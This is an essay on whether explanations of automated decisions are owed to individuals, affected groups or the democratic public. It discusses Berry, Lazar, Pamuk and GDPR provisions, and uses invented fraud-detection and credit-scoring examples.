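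Suppose a city uses software to choose which of its 20,000 benefit claimants to investigate for fraud. It selects 1,000 people. Of these, 500 come from the 4,000 claimants who moved house in the past year, and 500 from the other 16,000. The city therefore investigates 12.5% of recent movers but only about 3% of everyone else. Berry does not answer all four questions himself, but a defender of each version might answer them like this:

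| | Affected group | Whole public | Civic capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds it? | Claimants who moved recently | All the city's residents | Each resident |
| Who owes it? | The city | The city | The city, the state and schools |
| What must they explain or provide? | Why the software selects movers four times as often | Why the city uses the software, what it achieves and whom it burdens | The skills and opportunities to question such systems |
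| What follows a refusal? | A representative complains or sues | Voters or the council force the city to answer or stop | Pressure for better education and more open government |

Edwards and Veale doubt that individual explanations would reveal discrimination, and the affected group's claim to an explanation addresses that problem. All 1,000 people could receive truthful letters without learning that the city investigates movers four times as often. A mover whom the software has not yet selected would also have a reason to ask, although she has no decision to contest.

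It is harder to say who would speak for the group. Recent movers aren't organized, and software may single out people with even less in common, such as those who moved and changed banks in the same year. HIIG's *Why explainable AI needs such a thing as Society* (2022), a post from a German internet research institute, proposes a "public advocate" to bring collective interests into explainable AI. Somebody would have to choose the advocate, and people who don't know they belong to a group would struggle to object if the advocate represented it badly.

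A social right to explanation can make it easier for workers to organise. Berry's chapter describes how software manages gig workers through pay, ratings and reviews. In *Critical Digital Theory* (2024), he quotes the labour theorist Harry Braverman, who wrote in 1974 that workers understand less of the labour process as more science enters it. Berry thinks this has new significance now that algorithms and AI obscure how work is organised. The Uber and Ola drivers in Amsterdam had to rely on their individual rights, but much of what they wanted to know, such as how the companies allocated rides, concerned all of them.

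A claim held by the whole public doesn't require identifying a group, but it may leave out the people most affected. Berry writes of "citizens", but many people subject to government software are not citizens. Pamuk's main example is the "Catch and Revoke" policy that the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, announced in March 2025. The State Department used an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups. According to news reports, it revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. The government did not show the students its evidence or explain how it used the tool. American citizens could demand an explanation to hold their government to account, but the students would need a claim of their own, as individuals or as a group.

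It is also less clear what private companies owe the public. Berry wants to challenge technology platforms as well as governments, but a lender with 200 customers has little power over anyone else. SCHUFA has much more. A defender of a social right would need to say how much power makes a company answerable to people who have no dealings with it.

The civic capacity looks least like an ordinary right, because no single refusal would breach it. A council that declined to discuss its fraud software could reply that residents had many other chances to learn about algorithms. But rights to education also concern long-term provision, and a state with no schools clearly violates them. A state could similarly violate a right to this civic capacity if it prevented ordinary people from learning how it used computers to govern them.

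### From Recital 71 to a social right

Berry connects his proposal to the GDPR by quoting Recital 71's right "to obtain an explanation". He argues that explainability goes beyond legal rights, because it has also created a "normative potential for a social right to explanation".

In his 2019 talk, he went further and said that national legislation putting the GDPR into effect, such as the UK's Data Protection Act 2018, "creates what we might call the social right to explanation". If so, the social right would be little more than a new name for the individual one, since that legislation gives the explanation to the data subject. The chapter leaves this sentence out and describes the legislation only as creating a legal regime that can enforce rights connected with computer systems.

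The weaker claim is easier to defend, because Recital 71 does not entail a social right. It provides for an explanation to one person of a decision that affects her. Someone could consistently accept this and deny that her neighbours or the general public are owed anything. The 2025 judgment in CK's case gave the individual right a stronger legal basis than it had when Berry wrote, but the Court linked that right to contesting a decision, and most of the public has no decision to contest.

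Berry does not define "normative potential". He may mean that the GDPR has changed what people expect. Someone who can ask a bank to explain an automated refusal may begin to expect the same openness about her city's fraud detection software. Berry sees a new demand for explanation in calls to ban facial recognition and in unease about algorithms in the courts. These examples don't show that the GDPR caused the demand, and people can come to expect something, such as free delivery, without having a right to it.

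Another reading comes from critical theory, the philosophical tradition Berry works in. His research project, as described on the website of the Frankfurt research centre Normative Orders (*Prof. David M. Berry*, 2024), aims to provide an "immanent critique" of the claims made for smart technologies, which means judging something by the standards it claims to meet. A critic could argue that the EU has accepted that people should be able to understand the automated decisions that govern them, so a city that explains each case but refuses to discuss the overall pattern falls short of the EU's own standard. The city could reply that the EU promised explanations to individuals, and that each has received one.

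A defender can answer this in the case of the affected group. If explanations are meant to let people contest decisions, a claimant who suspects discrimination may need to know that the software selects movers four times as often. A purpose the Court has already recognised would then support giving her information about the group. This would extend the individual right, but it still starts from someone with a decision to contest.

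The GDPR's right to an explanation doesn't help a resident who has never claimed benefits. Her claim to an explanation needs a separate premise about democracy, such as Lazar's (2022) view in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that people must be able to tell whether those who govern them do so legitimately. The GDPR can be an example of a society taking explanations seriously, but it doesn't supply that premise.

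### What if an institution refuses?

Berry names no court or regulator that could compel an institution to explain itself, and no penalty for refusing. CK spent years trying to get an explanation even with a regulator's order and a court judgment, and a public with neither would be in a weaker position. *AI and transparency* (2024) makes a similar criticism of the wider debate, which it says has failed to establish institutions through which civil society could control how organisations use AI.

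A defender can reply that a moral right may exist before anyone enforces it. Women had a claim to vote before parliaments recognised it, and stating that claim helped them win the vote. Voters and journalists can also punish a council that refuses to answer. This is a fair defence of the idea, but it offers people little against a credit agency that they did not elect and cannot easily avoid.

Berry's preference for processes makes enforcement harder. He criticises explanatory products partly because companies design them to satisfy the law, but it is much easier for a judge to check that a company has handed over a document than that a public has understood a decision. The law could instead enforce the conditions for a good process. It could forbid the city to use the fraud software until it had published its selection rates, held a hearing and answered written questions. A court could check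 each step. Residents might still leave the hearing confused, so Berry's proposal also depends on education.

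## Are explanations owed to the democratic public?

Lazar, a political philosopher at the Australian National University, thinks institutions owe explanations primarily to the political community, whereas Vredenburgh defends a right held by the people about whom institutions decide. In Lazar's view, a city that uses software to detect benefit fraud is governing in its residents' name, and they can judge whether it governs properly only if it can explain what it does. The city would therefore owe an explanation even to a resident who has never claimed benefits and so has no decision to contest.

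### Power, legitimacy and authority

Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options or attitudes when they can't do the same to you. Software can concentrate this power. For example, an American company sells COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and courts in many places consult it before deciding whom to detain until trial. If the company's chief executive told the engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness, bail decisions could change in dozens of jurisdictions. Previously, nobody could have done this without going through the legislature or the courts.

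Lazar doesn't think power is always bad, since it can protect the weak or make a society more just. But it is in tension with individual liberty, with people's standing as moral equals, and with a community's ability to shape the terms of its own shared life. He therefore sets three standards for it:

- *substantive justification*, which means using power for good ends;
- *procedural legitimacy*, which means keeping within the rules that limit how one may use it;
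- *proper authority*, which means having the right to use it at all.

For Lazar, legitimacy requires officials to use no more power than they need, to apply publicly known rules consistently, and to face people who can challenge their decisions and eventually replace them. This is narrower than the everyday sense, in which a "legitimate government" is usually one with a right to rule. Lazar would call that right "authority", and he thinks it comes from democratic authorisation.

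A city that caught only real fraudsters, but did so by illegally reading everyone's messages, would be pursuing a good end without legitimacy. A software contractor that decided by itself which kinds of claimant to investigate would lack authority, even if its choices were sensible.

### Why power must be open to inspection

Lazar argues that legitimacy and authority both depend on a *publicity requirement*. A reasonably competent member of the community must be able to determine whether those who govern her meet the two standards. He imagines a state that does everything well but gives its citizens no way to find out whether it follows its own rules, and he thinks such a state fails almost by definition.

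Lazar's best argument that explanations are owed to the public is that residents can't hold a city to its rules if they can't tell when it breaks them. He also claims that people who can't tell whether an institution treats them as equals are not its equals, because a social relation consists partly in how the people in it understand it. That seems too strong. A secret program might treat every claimant identically, and residents could then complain that they had no way to check, but not that it had treated them unequally. Lazar doesn't need this claim, because rules do little to limit a city's power if nobody outside its government can check whether it follows them.

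Lazar's example about authority is an imaginary town that appoints 100 litter constables by a secret random draw and keeps no record of it. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. She can't show that she has any authority over you, and he concludes that the town has failed to give her any.

This is convincing, but the constable only needs to prove that she was appointed, not explain how she chooses whom to fine. A city could publish the council vote that approved its fraud software without revealing how the software selects people. The example therefore supports an audit trail, a record that connects each decision to someone with the authority to make it. The case for explaining the selection itself has to rest on accountability, or on Lazar's comparison with a man who bases every decision on his horoscope and happens to do well. That man directs his own life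 less than someone who makes the same choices and understands them, and Lazar thinks the same is true of a community that governs itself through models nobody understands.

### An ability to explain

If the city owes the explanation to the community, Lazar requires only that it be able to explain its decisions when asked, so it does not have to write to all 1,000 claimants its software selects. Often it can explain the system as a whole rather than each decision separately. He thinks this is particularly appropriate when each decision matters little but the total effect is large, as when a social media platform decides which posts to promote.

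This makes the duty less demanding than an individual right, but an institution can breach it before anyone asks for an explanation. If the city retrains its software every month and deletes the old version, for example, it has already breached the duty, because it can no longer explain why it investigated the people it did last spring.

Lazar thinks the explanation should cover which rules the system applies, what data it learned from, whether it treats similar people alike, and whether a trivial change in someone's data would reverse the result. It does not have to describe the mathematics. Institutions should also disclose where they relied on a correlation when they needed a cause, and who was responsible for the choices behind the system. One of his examples is the Australian welfare system that applied an unjustified rule by averaging people's annual income. Discovering this did not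 require analysing a complex model.

### The argument from public reason

In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Reuben Binns reaches a similar conclusion using a different argument, based on the idea of *public reason*. This is the idea that laws and political institutions must be "justifiable to each of us by reference to ...", a definition Binns quotes from the philosopher Jonathan Quong. People reasonably disagree about religion and morality. If a rule makes sense only to those who hold a disputed belief, everyone else has to submit to the believers' will. A city may defend its fraud checks by saying that they protect public money, a reason people of any faith can assess, but not by saying that God condemns idleness.

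The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure derives a legal duty from this idea. Organisations that automate decisions affecting people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities should have to show that they can explain and justify those decisions. Critics reply that human minds are opaque too, since nobody can observe how a caseworker's brain reaches a decision. Maclure answers that this compares the software with an isolated brain, whereas people reason within institutions. A caseworker writes down her reasons, a supervisor may review them, and a tribunal may hear an appeal. Maclure therefore doesn't insist on models that people can interpret directly, and thinks institutional solutions are often more trustworthy than technical ones.

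*Explainability, public reason, and medical artificial intelligence* replies that the argument fails on either of two readings. If public reason requires decision-makers to know how the AI works, it is too demanding, because regulators can establish that a medical tool is safe and accurate without knowing this. If it requires only reasons for allowing AI in a given field, governments already owe people such reasons for other policies, and can give them for an opaque tool that has performed well in tests.

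The second reading still gives residents the city's case for using the software, which they want. It also fits a distinction that Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, take from the philosophy of action, between the motivating reason that moved someone to act and the normative reason that justifies the act. Muralidharan and Savulescu similarly argue that people who want to challenge decisions need AI that is justifiable, not AI whose workings are transparent.

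Lazar thinks a justification alone is not enough. A city might adopt its software because a councillor's friend sells it, and later argue very well that it protects public money. Residents need to know what the city did and who decided it, as well as whether the city could defend the result. Lazar is also less demanding than Binns about the reasons. He probably cares less that everyone could accept them than that they are on the public record, where people can object.

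### What makes a public explanation good?

Pamuk complains that philosophers have defended explanations without asking which kind the public could use. She thinks a good explanation must be intelligible to ordinary people, appeal to values, and cover the whole system. Explanations aimed at individuals can even increase the state's power over them. She imagines a child protection program that tells parents what they must do to keep their child, such as give up alcohol or move house. The parents could hardly refuse, and they would have no way to question whether the change made sense.

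Pamuk wants officials to justify a system's goals and effects, but technical methods of explanation focus on the result in one case or on the decision rule. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) had already made a related proposal in *Transparency as design publicity*, that an institution should explain an algorithm by stating its purpose and giving evidence of how far it achieves that purpose.

Her best example comes from Britain, where the Covid-19 pandemic forced the government to cancel the A-level exams taken at the end of school. It set grades with a fairly simple algorithm instead, relying partly on each school's past results and on how teachers ranked their students. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and the algorithm lowered the grades of good students at large state schools the most. Telling each student what would have produced a better grade would have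 hidden this pattern. The government's account of its goals was more useful. It had wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep results in line with earlier years, and people could see how those choices had led to the outcome. Protests followed, and the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned.

Pamuk uses the case against Lazar. A minister had authorised the algorithm, it followed rules, and it did not discriminate on any ground the law prohibits. She concludes that it met his standards, although the public rightly found it unfair. But Pamuk underestimates what Lazar asks for. He wants institutions to treat similar cases alike, but the algorithm could give two equally good students different grades because of their schools. He also wants institutions to reveal the value judgements in a system's design, so the government would have had to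 disclose much the same information under either theory. Pamuk's theory improves on Lazar's by letting the public set the standard of fairness through politics, so that it can reject a system that broke no rule.

### Karlan and Kugelberg's objections

Karlan and Kugelberg's criticism also covers rights based on public reason and rights to have a whole system explained. The city's fraud software illustrates why such a right might be impossible to satisfy, unnecessary, or a poor way to get what matters. If the city had to give a reason for every number inside a complex model, nobody could do it. If it only had to justify its decision to use the software, the right might add nothing, since a council already owes residents reasons for decisions such as closing a library. And if residents mainly want fewer innocent people investigated, better testing might help more than any explanation.

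The objection that explanation is impossible does not affect Lazar or Pamuk, because neither asks for the meaning of every number. The objection that a right to explanation is unnecessary is a good argument against a *separate* right for algorithms, but it does not show that residents lack a claim, because the city must still fulfill its existing duty. Buying software can also leave the city unable to do so. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* notes that governments often get these tools from private vendors, which makes it even harder for the public to know what the government is doing.

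There may be very few cases in which only an explanation would catch a mistake, but that matters less for a public explanation, because a city can write one account for everybody instead of thousands of letters.

Their objection to holding automated decisions to a higher standard than other policies applies here too, since governments close schools because of epidemic models that few parents could follow. Lazar, like Vredenburgh, can reply that his argument is about power, whatever tools officials use, so a health ministry also owes the public an explanation. That reply is consistent, but it commits him to requiring more of ordinary government than someone who only wanted rules for AI might expect.

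### Citizens and experts

Most residents will never read an account of the fraud software, but they can benefit if a few others do. Suppose 200 of the city's 300,000 residents open the report, and five notice that recent movers bear most of the burden. Those five can alert a councillor or a newspaper. Lazar requires only that a reasonably competent citizen *could* judge the system, so a report can pass his test even if few people read it, as long as it doesn't take a statistician to follow. Pamuk admits that even a good explanation achieves little without an engaged audience and effective ways to sanction officials.

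One could argue that a city should hire experts to check its software instead of explaining it to the public. Most patients would choose a treatment that works over one that doctors can explain, and people might reasonably want the same from government. Lazar answers that medicine has three advantages: researchers can test treatments in randomised trials, patients have good reasons to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to recover. These conditions are often missing elsewhere. For example, if a judge detains a man because a program predicts he will reoffend, nobody can find out whether he would have done so.

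His reply is weaker for the fraud software, because the city could investigate 500 claimants at random and compare the results with the software's selections. Auditors could then tell residents how accurate the software is, but not how many innocent people the city should investigate to catch one fraudster, because that is a choice about values.

Pamuk's account of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supports this point. The county uses a program to score the risk that a child will suffer abuse or neglect, and staff consider the score when deciding whether to send an investigator. The county has been unusually open about the program, publishing much of its data and commissioning two outside evaluations and an ethics study. Researchers still disagreed, with one evaluation finding no significant racial bias and other researchers finding racial disparities in the predictions. Staff had reduced these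 disparities because they distrusted the scores. Pamuk argues that county officials never publicly defended the trade-offs they had made.

The case shows that experts can study a system at length without settling whether it is fair. It doesn't show that a public debate would have gone better, because the county never held the kind she wants. But the article excerpted in The Living Library's *Democratic self-government and the algocratic shortcut* warns that government by algorithm reduces people's voice in politics, and leaving questions of fairness to auditors could do the same. A city can avoid this by having auditors measure a system's effects and elected officials defend them in public.

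*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* raises a different doubt by asking why an explanation from decision-makers should be better than one we find ourselves. An outside researcher might discover that the software selects recent movers four times as often as other claimants, which could be enough to expose an injustice. But she would need the city's data, and only the city can say why it accepted the pattern.

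### A benefits agency's fraud model

The city's software is the easier case for Lazar's theory, since the city governs its residents and spends their money. Cofone argues in *Public Institutions Can’t Outsource Their Reasoning* that public agencies still have a duty to defend their reasoning when they use AI, though AI can make that duty harder to satisfy. His example is a self-learning algorithm that the Dutch tax authority used for most of the 2010s to look for possible fraud in childcare benefit claims.

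In the invented city, the software selects 500 of the 4,000 recent movers and 500 of the other 16,000 claimants for investigation. Suppose investigators find fraud by 25 of the movers and 50 of the others. Then the city has investigated 475 innocent movers, almost 12% of the group, and 450 innocent people among the others, less than 3%. It has investigated 19 innocent people for every fraudster it found among the movers, compared with nine among the others.

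These figures don't prove that the software is unfair, but residents can use them to decide what to ask. Lazar would want to know whether moving is appropriate evidence of fraud, whether a claimant would have escaped selection if she had moved a month earlier, and whether the council or the vendor chose to count it. Pamuk would ask officials to say openly why catching one fraudster justifies 19 investigations of innocent people.

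The city might object that fraudsters would exploit a full description of the system. Lazar accepts that some secrecy may be necessary and suggests explaining the system to the public's representatives instead, as an army should explain its use of AI to a parliamentary committee but not to the enemy. The city could publish the results for each group and privately show councillors the detailed factors. Residents would then have to trust those councillors, some of whom may belong to the party that bought the software.

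### A private lender's score

Lazar mentions judging creditworthiness as one way AI gives companies power over people. But his strict standards apply only when the stakes are high and someone uses power to *govern*, which he defines as settling on, implementing and enforcing the norms that determine how an institution functions. An earlier draft, *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, applied them to almost all power. The exceptions were matters such as personal relationships and some gifts, where a person owes nobody a particular decision.

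A lender with 200 customers and many competitors would probably owe the public an explanation of its scorecard under the earlier draft, unless a loan counts as a gift. It probably would not under the final version, because it applies its own rules to its own money and applicants can go elsewhere. The final version's result seems better, because although a refused applicant may have her own claim to an explanation, the public has no obvious stake in how a small firm chooses its customers.

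A national credit agency has much more power. If most banks, landlords and phone companies rely on its score, a change in its criteria alters who can borrow, rent or get a phone contract across the country, which comes much closer to governing. Because Lazar allows explanations to representatives, the agency could explain its method to a regulator or a parliamentary committee without revealing it to competitors. SCHUFA has already published its criteria, but the public would also need to know which groups score worse under them and why SCHUFA considers this acceptable.

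Lazar gives two reasons to doubt that people consented to the agency's terms, as it might claim in reply. Data from people who agree can reveal things about people who did not, and consent means little when people would lose too much by refusing. For example, a tenant who can't rent a flat without a credit check has not freely accepted the agency's rules.

Lazar's clearest corporate examples are online platforms. Governments often shield platforms from liability for pirated material if they remove it promptly, so platforms have an incentive to remove too much. Lazar thinks they are in effect rewriting copyright law without authorisation. Aytac, in *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control*, proposes that boards of randomly selected citizens govern the big platforms' algorithms. He argues that this would check the companies' power without giving governments too much of it. A board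 could change a system it found unfair, whereas a public that has only received an explanation still has to persuade somebody else to act.

### A duty or a right?

Lazar writes mainly of duties, but a duty owed to someone normally gives that person a claim. If I promise you a lift to the station, you may insist on it, while a bystander may only criticize me for forgetting. Lazar says that institutions owe explanations to the political community, so the community has a right to them. He says they also owe explanations to the people whose freedom a system restricts. The foreign students whose visas the US government revoked would therefore have a claim even though they cannot vote.

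Pamuk borrows the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's distinction between *forensic* and *agent-centred* accountability. In forensic accountability, someone assesses an official's conduct against an existing rule, and the official answers to nobody in particular. In agent-centred accountability, an agent answers to the people she works for, who may demand an account and judge it by their own standards. This gives them a right to an account, whereas forensic accountability creates only a duty. Pamuk classes Lazar's theory as forensic because it relies on procedural rules. But Lazar also describes officials as proxies who act in the public's name, which fits the agent-centred kind at least as well.

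It is less clear that any one resident can exercise this right. A community has a right to dismiss its government, but one voter can't do so alone, and the right to an explanation might work through the council in the same way. That would leave the recent movers in a weak position, because they are a fifth of the claimants but a much smaller share of the voters, and a council that is content with its software has little reason to ask about them. Berry's social right has the same problem. The city could reduce this problem by letting a small group of residents, say 100 who sign a petition, require a public answer without the council's approval.

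## Can the GDPR support claims by groups or by society?

Lazar and Pamuk discuss what institutions ought to explain to the public. People who recently moved house and suspect a lender treats them unfairly would also want to know whether the law already entitles them to an answer. The GDPR gives the right to an explanation to individuals, but some of its other provisions deal with whole systems.

### Whose right is it?

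Article 15 gives "the data subject" a right of access to data "concerning him or her". Someone who has never dealt with the lender will usually have no data there to request. A group has no claim under Article 15 because only a living person can be a data subject. If 100 movers each send a request, the lender must explain each person's decision, but it doesn't have to disclose how movers fare as a group.

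This fits the reasoning in CK's case, which based the right on a person's need to contest the decision about her. In paragraph 54, the Court of Justice of the EU listed other rights, all held by individuals, that access helps people use, including the rights to correct or erase data, object to its use, go to court and claim compensation.

The movers could base one argument on the reference to compensation. A woman who sues a lender for discrimination may need to compare her file with other applicants'. A court could therefore read "meaningful information" as including approval rates for people like her. That would go beyond the judgment, which requires an account of how the controller used her data. But the lender could disclose these rates without exposing other people's data, because an approval rate for 1,000 applicants identifies none of them.

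A broader collective reading of the GDPR would go against its structure. Nolan argues in a thesis on EU data protection law that the individual is central to that law. The GDPR applies only to personal data, and whether an organisation may process them depends closely on how the processing affects an individual's interests.

### What true explanations can leave out

A lender's letters can be truthful to each person and still not show how it treats a whole group, as with the invented city's fraud checks. The invented lender from the earlier sections starts everyone at 400 points. It adds 40 for each €1,000 of monthly income and 10 for each year at an address, subtracts 60 for each missed payment, and approves anyone with at least 500.

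Suppose 1,000 recent movers and 1,000 long-settled people apply for loans. The movers have been at their address for one year and the others for nine. The groups are otherwise identical, and people with the same income and payment record are equally likely to repay whether or not they moved recently.

| Applicants in each group | Monthly income | Missed payments | Would repay | Recent movers' score | Long-settled applicants' score |
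|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | €3,000 | 0 | 95% | 530 (approved) | 610 (approved) |
| 400 | €2,000 | 0 | 95% | 490 (refused) | 570 (approved) |
| 200 | €2,000 | 2 | 70% | 370 (refused) | 450 (refused) |

The lender approves 40% of the movers and 80% of the long-settled applicants, although 90% of each group would repay. The whole difference comes from the 400 movers who scored 490, of whom 380 would have repaid.

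Each of those movers could receive an excellent explanation. She would learn that she got 80 points for her income and 10 for one year at her address, and that a second year would have got her the loan. She would know that her recent move had counted against her, but not that the lender refuses movers three times as often as other people, or that moving is unrelated to repayment in this example. Even if all 600 refused movers compared their letters, they would have no figures for the long-settled applicants.

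The lender may not have all the information either, because it only learns whether people repay if it lends to them. Among those it approved, 95% of both groups repay. This is a reason to doubt the points for a long stay, but it doesn't show whether the refused movers would have repaid. To find out, the lender could approve a random sample of people who scored just under 500. Somebody therefore has to look for the problem, with access to all the records and perhaps the power to order such a test.

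### Recital 4

Recital 4 of the GDPR states that the right to data protection is not absolute, that it "must be considered in relation to its function in society", and that it has to be balanced against other fundamental rights. The quoted phrase might suggest that explanations should serve the public as well as the person who asks, if it is read without the rest of the sentence. In paragraph 68 of the judgment in CK's case, the Court cited the recital to introduce the limits that trade secrets and other people's data place on access.

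Recital 4 is not binding, so it doesn't entitle the movers or the public to any information, but it might help them indirectly. If a lender claims that its approval rates are a trade secret, a court could count the interest of other movers in favour of disclosure. The Court has not endorsed this use of the recital.

### What impact assessments reveal

Article 35 is more promising because it concerns the system rather than one person's result. The lender must assess the risks before it begins large-scale profiling that leads to significant decisions. At that stage, it could run its formula on past applications and find that movers would do much worse.

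Article 35(9) also requires controllers to "seek the views of data subjects or their representatives", though only where appropriate and without prejudice to commercial interests. Kaminski and Malgieri (2025), in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, consider this a significant requirement on paper, but point out that the regulators' guidelines suggest a simple survey could be enough. Because the article doesn't specify what people must be told before they are consulted, a lender could ask customers whether they mind it using their address, and record the answers without telling anyone the approval rates.

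The lender will know what its assessment found, and the data protection authority can ask to see the assessment. The people consulted see whatever the lender chooses to show them, and the public may see nothing. Kaminski and Malgieri note in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Under the GDPR* (2021) that the guidelines recommend public input and publication as good practice, but that the law requires neither. They describe the process as "a form of monitored self-regulation".

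### What regulators can find out

Article 58 lets a data protection authority carry out audits and obtain all the personal data and other information it needs, so it does not have to rely on what the lender chooses to report. None of the other tools gives an outsider such complete access. The authority could use the lender's records to calculate the approval rates for both groups. If it found an infringement, it could order changes, ban the processing or impose a fine.

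But the authority has to decide to investigate, and refused movers will seldom complain about a disparity they don't know exists. Article 54(2) also binds its staff to professional secrecy about confidential information. Article 58(3) lets authorities issue opinions to parliament and the public, but it doesn't require them to publish the figures from an investigation.

The Uber fine followed complaints from 171 drivers, submitted by a human rights organisation. The case shows that enforcing the GDPR does not necessarily explain an automated system to the public. The EDPB's summary describes the kinds of decisions that broke the law, but not how often the software wrongly flagged drivers for fraud, or whether it flagged some groups of drivers more than others.

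### Organisations that act for people

Under Article 80(1), a person can authorise a non-profit organisation to complain or sue for her, and also to claim compensation for her if national law allows it. The organisation must have public-interest aims and be active in data protection. Article 80(2) lets member states allow such organisations to act without a person's authorisation, but they cannot then claim compensation.

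Article 80 lists complaints and legal actions, but not access requests. An organisation acting on its own initiative can challenge a lender's practices, but the article doesn't give it a right to an explanation of how the lender treats movers. It could combine the explanations that volunteers request for themselves. If 100 typical applicants from each group took part, the difference between 40 and 80 approvals would be obvious. Real volunteers would be less typical because people are more likely to ask for an explanation after a refusal.

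The Court of Justice has read Article 80(2) broadly. In *Case C-319/20* (2022), Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked whether a consumer association could sue Facebook's owner without authorisation from any user. The Court of Justice answered that the GDPR allows national laws that let associations do so "independently of the infringement of specific rights of the data subjects" (quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons). In July 2024 it added, in the same dispute, that an association may sue because a company failed to tell users clearly why it was processing their data and who would receive it.

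The 2024 ruling lets an organisation enforce a duty to inform on behalf of many people. By similar reasoning, an organisation could sue a lender whose privacy notice leaves out the logic of its score. But if the organisation won, the lender would only have to provide the information the GDPR already requires, which doesn't include approval rates.

Collective actions about data are now common, though they usually aim to stop a practice or obtain money. BEUC's *From Collective Harm to Redress* (2026) reports that in May a Dutch organisation sued the advertising company AppLovin for allegedly tracking at least 8.5 million people. In June the privacy organisation noyb announced a class action against CRIF, one of Austria's largest credit agencies. The organisation alleges that CRIF holds data on almost every adult in the country and bases about 90% of their scores mainly on address, gender and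 age. It has applied for an injunction and plans to seek around €500 for each person affected.

Austria's Supreme Court has held that CRIF's collection of data from address publishers breached the principle of purpose limitation, which restricts the reuse of data for new purposes. According to noyb's *Oberster Gerichtshof*, the ruling makes a class action possible. noyb has also sent SCHUFA a formal warning and opened a list for people interested in joining a case against it (*‘Shadow database’ scandal*).

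If noyb's figure is right, the public has already learned something from the CRIF case that no individual explanation would have revealed. But noyb supplied the figure, and neither an injunction nor a payment of €500 would oblige CRIF to publish how different groups fare. The case could also end in a settlement. A 2020 EU directive on collective actions for consumers requires a court or an administrative authority to approve settlements. It also lets member states add a power to reject unfair settlements and a right for consumers not to be bound by a settlement. According to BEUC, Austria does not appear to have adopted either safeguard. Even if it had, both would mainly protect the people entitled to the money.

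Whether for-profit companies can bring these cases is still unsettled. MLex's *Profit-making model for mass GDPR claims lands at EU's top court* (2026) reports that a court in Leipzig has referred to the Court of Justice a case in which a debt-collection company pooled the claims of more than 50 victims of a cyberattack and sued in its own name. Article 80 mentions only non-profit bodies. If companies can also bring such cases, more people may receive compensation, but a company paid from the proceeds has little reason to insist on public disclosure.

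### Combining individual rights and oversight

Kaminski (2019), in *Binary Governance*, argues that individual rights and oversight of whole systems depend on each other. She distinguishes three reasons for regulating automated decisions: to respect people's dignity, to make sure the reasoning behind decisions is legitimate, and to prevent problems such as error and bias. No single approach deals with all three. An audit could reveal the disparity between movers and long-settled applicants, but it would not tell a refused mover why she was refused. She would learn that from an explanation of her refusal, which would not reveal the disparity.

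Kaminski therefore favours combining individual rights with "collaborative governance", in which regulators and companies supervise systems together. She thinks this arrangement will fail unless it is accountable to the public and the people affected. Where that accountability is missing, as it largely is in the GDPR, individual rights can help make the arrangement legitimate.

In the lending example, the explanation one mover receives might lead her to complain about the points for her address. The authority could then obtain the lender's records, find the disparity and publish it, which would give hundreds of others a reason to contest their refusals. The two approaches could plausibly support each other in this way, but only if somebody complains and the authority chooses to publish. Kaminski accepts that the approaches can also be in tension. For instance, an authority might take a lack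 of complaints as a sign that a system is working well.

Kaminski and Malgieri's 2025 article proposes making these links compulsory. Many challenges could oblige a company to reassess its system and notify the regulator, and in serious cases the regulator could withdraw the system from use. A group could have its own right to contest, so one successful challenge might lead the lender to reconsider all 400 movers who scored 490. Regulators could also share the results of risk assessments with affected groups without disclosing trade secrets. The article recommends these measures to lawmakers and regulators, and most would be new.

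### Harm to groups and to society

In *Personal data for decisional purposes in the age of analytics*, Mantelero (2016) points out that organisations analyse data to find patterns in the behaviour of groups, communities and even whole countries, but the holder of data protection rights "has always been the data subject". He proposes adding a *collective dimension* to data protection, which would protect groups from discriminatory and invasive processing and include arrangements for representing their interests. Articles 35 and 80 of the GDPR provide some of the procedures for this, but they don't give groups rights of their own.

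*Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) goes further by separating harm to a group from harm to society. Collective harm is the sum of the harm to a group's members, such as the 380 reliable movers who did not get a loan. Societal harm affects an interest that everyone shares. If credit scores made it risky to move for work, employers and towns that need workers could suffer even without applying for a loan. Smuha's own examples are damage to equality, democracy and the rule of law.

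She gives three reasons why individual rights often fail to prevent such harm. People may not know about the harm or be able to prove it, which she calls the *knowledge gap problem*. The harm to each person may be too small to justify a challenge (the *threshold problem*). Few people would be as persistent as CK. People may also accept a practice because they benefit from it, even though it harms others (the *egocentrism problem*).

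Smuha looks to environmental law, because it lets people act without proving that pollution has harmed them personally. She recommends published impact assessments that the public can comment on, an independent body to monitor the effects of AI, and a right for anyone to challenge public decisions that ignore these requirements. These would be new laws, so her argument is better evidence of a gap in the GDPR than of an implicit social right. *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by Sweden's trade policy agency, Kommerskollegium, finds that the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems still fall outside EU rules.

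### Would this ask too much of data protection law?

One could object that data protection law would become unworkable if it had to deal with every social effect of software. An authority that had to judge whether movers should get as many loans as other people would need to understand credit risk, banking rules and discrimination law, while still answering individual complaints. Its findings might also conflict with those of the financial regulator. A lender would normally need data on ethnicity to find out whether a score disadvantages an ethnic minority, but the GDPR allows the use of such data only under strict conditions.

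The GDPR's scope would also make it an odd basis for a general right. Suppose a city used software to decide which neighbourhoods should lose their library, based only on anonymous statistics. Residents would have as much reason to ask for an explanation as if the software had used their personal data, but the GDPR would not apply.

Some critics therefore want to replace the individual approach. Viljoen (2021) argues that the way organisations use data can create or worsen unjust relations between people, and proposes "more democratic institutions of data governance" instead of individual rights. *From Privacy to Infrastructure Regulation* is more optimistic about existing law. It describes data protection as a system for managing the flow of data fairly, distinct from privacy, and recommends strengthening it through institutional accountability and public participation in monitoring. On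 that view, one purpose of data protection is to supervise the effects on groups.

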